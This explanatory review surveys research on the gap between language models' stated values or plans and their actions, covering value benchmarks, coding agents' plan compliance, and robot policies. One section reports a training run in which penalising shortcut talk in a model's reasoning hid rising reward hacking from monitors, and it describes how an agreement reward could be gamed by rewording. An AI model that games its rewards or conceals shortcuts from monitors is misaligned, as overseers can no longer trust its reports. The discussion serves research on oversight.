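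In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared what a model says it values with what it says it would do. They combined 12 countries, 11 topics such as work and religion, and 56 values such as loyalty and social power. For each of the 7,392 combinations, they asked a model whether it agreed with the value, and separately had it choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. They used eight wordings of each question and averaged the answers.

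In one example, a model disagreed with "social power" at work in India but then chose to make decisions for the team and enforce its own deadlines. Across seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the answers conflicted in 14 to 19 per cent of combinations. The paper's headline measure makes the problem look worse. It is the F1 score, here

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,DD}{2\,DD + DA + AD}$$

where *DD* counts the cases in which the model disagreed both times, and *DA* and *AD* count the conflicts. The many cases in which the model agreed both times don't appear in the formula. GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 0.18 and GPT-4o-mini 0.56, although their conflict rates are 19 and 15 per cent.

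Some of the conflicts may come from faulty questions. A language model wrote the actions, and when people from the relevant cultures checked 90 of them, they judged 88 per cent to be correct. The 12 per cent error rate is not far below the rate of conflicts.

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, which has 1,225 pairs of questions. In one pair, the first question is whether children should learn to compete or co-operate, and the second is which activity the model would organise as a counsellor at a summer camp. The score is the share of pairs in which both answers express the same view, so random answers would score 0.50. The table gives the results for six of the twelve models.

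| Model | Opinions | Ethical values | Other values | Economic theory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.49 |

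A low score can mean that a model has no strong preference between the answers. Suppose it gives "co-operate" a probability of 51 per cent in the first question and 49 per cent in the second. Its top answers conflict, but the probabilities have hardly changed. The researchers therefore also compared the probabilities, on a scale where 1 means identical. Mistral 7B without instruction training scored 0.97 on this scale, although only 63 per cent of its answers matched, so it mostly had no strong preference.

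After instruction training, the share of Mistral's answers that matched rose slightly, to 66 per cent, but its probability score fell to 0.73. Xu and colleagues conclude from such falls that instruction training makes inconsistency worse. However, each conflict lowers this score far more for a model that answers confidently than for an undecided one.

Their training experiments are more informative. They trained models to reverse their answers to either the opinion questions or the action questions, then checked whether answers to the other kind changed too. The trained answers changed readily, but the others changed much less, and many of those that did change went the wrong way. Training on automatically generated pairs, in which the opinion and the action expressed the same view, worked better. It brought Mistral's consistency to 0.86, compared with 0.71 for training that repeated the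 original questions and 0.74 for paraphrases.

### Does a different question explain the gap?

These conflicts may come from the questions themselves. One pair in the Words and Deeds test asks whether all children should complete their education before starting work, and then what a career counsellor should do for a student who is struggling at school. A sensible person could say yes to the first and still suggest vocational training to this student. The answers need not contradict each other, because the second question adds facts.

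People show a similar gap. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten values, then asked them to choose actions in situations taken from Reddit posts. The correlation between the values they reported and the values their choices reflected was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. All ten models made nearly the same choices, and so did the people on average. This could be because some of the suggested actions were better advice, whatever values the person or model held.

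Changes in wording alone don't seem to explain the inconsistency. In the Words and Deeds test, models mostly kept their answers when researchers paraphrased a question, and the inconsistency was about as large when the researchers wrote new situations for the same opinions. But paraphrasing can't remove the difference between a general question and a particular case.

Huang and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to removing it by keeping the situation and the possible actions the same. They first asked four models which action best expressed a given value, and the models were right 88.7 per cent of the time on average. When they asked the models to answer as a person who held that value, accuracy fell most for Gemini 2.5 Pro, by an average of 3.9 percentage points. With the context fixed, most of the gap between recognising an action and choosing it disappeared.

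In *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, Shi, Li and colleagues ask a model how it would respond if its input changed in a particular way. This design also helps, because the model's claim is then about a specific case they can test rather than a general principle.

The bandit task avoids the objection best. The model calculates the scores and presses the button in the same answer, using the same information, and is told to act on the scores. Its choice also has consequences, whereas in the tests of values the "deed" is only another answer to a multiple-choice question.

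### Software agents and the plans they receive

Agents that repair software take many steps, so there are more chances to compare what they say with what they do. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which an agent tried to fix real bugs. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the repair with tests. The runs used four language models, including GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1.

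They measured compliance by combining three scores:

$$PC = (PPC \cdot POC \cdot PPF)^{1/3}$$

*PPC* is the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out, and *POC* is the share that first appeared in the right order. *PPF* falls below 1 if the agent does kinds of work that aren't in the plan. An agent that finds the code, edits it and submits the result without any tests skips half the plan, but it still scores about 0.63 overall, from 0.5, 0.5 and 1 on the three measures.

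The models departed from the plan in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 did almost nothing outside the plan but often skipped or reordered phases. Devstral-small, a model specialised in programming, followed the phases in order but added a lot of other work.

Agents generally followed the plan more closely in runs that fixed the bug, but that doesn't show that following it helped, because a difficult bug can make an agent both abandon the plan and fail. Changing the plan gives better evidence. Without a plan, the agents fell back on routines from their training and fixed fewer bugs. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and improved results. Removing a phase made results worse even when the agents usually ignored that phase, so the words had some influence on the work even though the agents didn't follow them literally.

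Some departures from the standard plan were reasonable. On a harder set of bugs, compliance was 13 per cent lower on average, partly because agents checked their repairs with the project's existing tests instead of writing new ones. This counts as a departure because the plan doesn't include running existing tests, but a human programmer might well do the same.

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examines the instruction files that programmers put in their projects for coding agents. It checked 2,053 instructions against agents' code changes and found average compliance of 59.8 per cent. Agents tended to follow a given instruction either always or never, whereas forgetting at random should have given most instructions middling scores. An instruction that agents always follow may still have no effect, because they might have done the same thing without it. Testing this would require swapping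 the instruction for a different one, as with robots.

In both studies, someone other than the agent wrote the instructions, so the results show how well an agent does what it is told rather than whether it does what it has just said it will do. An agent might follow its own plan more closely, since the plan would probably match the routines it learned in training. Close agreement between the plan and the agent's actions would then be weak evidence that the plan controlled them.

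### When training penalises the words

Trying to fix a mismatch between an agent's words and actions by rewarding agreement, or by punishing text that announces bad behaviour, can go wrong. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe an example from Google, a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

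Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that didn't contribute to any production model. During training, words related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

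If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the signs of shortcuts in its solutions track the real number, it would have taken 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

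In a comparable run after the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the penalty, rather than training in general, caused the words to disappear. Cheng also notes that Gemini models do better than OpenAI's on a test of controlling what they write in their reasoning, so other models might respond less strongly to the same penalty.

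Google's penalty applied only to what the text said, but a reward for agreement between text and action has a similar weakness. Suppose a robot gets a point whenever a judge finds that its written plan matches its grip. It can get the point by writing "gently" and gripping at 6 newtons. It can also keep gripping at 12 newtons and write "firmly", or write only "pick up the egg", which is consistent with any grip. Training will favour whichever change is easiest to learn, and changing a word may well be easier than learning a new grip.

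The reward that Foutter and colleagues used for their driving model partly guards against this, because it also checks the text against the camera image. A safer method is for the trainer, not the model, to choose the word, inserting "gently" or "firmly" at random and rewarding the model only for applying a matching force. The model could then earn the reward only by changing its grip. This would make the word control the grip, but teaching the model to write "gently" when an egg needs it would take a separate reward, such as one for delivering eggs intact.

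### What carries over to robots

The bandit results make it less likely that better hardware alone would make robots do what they write. A model can reach the right conclusion, be able to act on it, and still do what has worked before. Robots that reach for the usual object when asked for another behave similarly. The habit of copying was also far stronger in the bandit model with 2 billion parameters than in the one with 27 billion, and the vision-language part of π0 has about 3 billion. Small models may therefore be more prone to let a habit override an instruction, though nobody has shown that the bandit models' copying and the robots' habit have the same cause.

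The training results from the Words and Deeds test probably apply to VLAs too, because a VLA also learns words and movements mostly from separate data. Teaching a robot to explain "gently" better should therefore do little to make it grip more gently. Recordings that pair the word with a measured force, like those for Tactile-VLA and Tabero, are closer to the paired training that worked better for Mistral.

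Some remedies for software agents don't transfer to robots. Reminders help a software agent because its plan gets buried in a long history of commands and error messages. A policy like π0 receives the whole instruction again with every action chunk, so forgetting can't explain why it ignores a word. Hidden shortcuts are also a poor explanation for DeepThinkVLA's behaviour, because its training never penalised what it wrote about an action.

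The biggest difference is that after a robot writes "gently", it must still turn the word into a force, and it can fail at that even if the word fully determines what it is trying to do.
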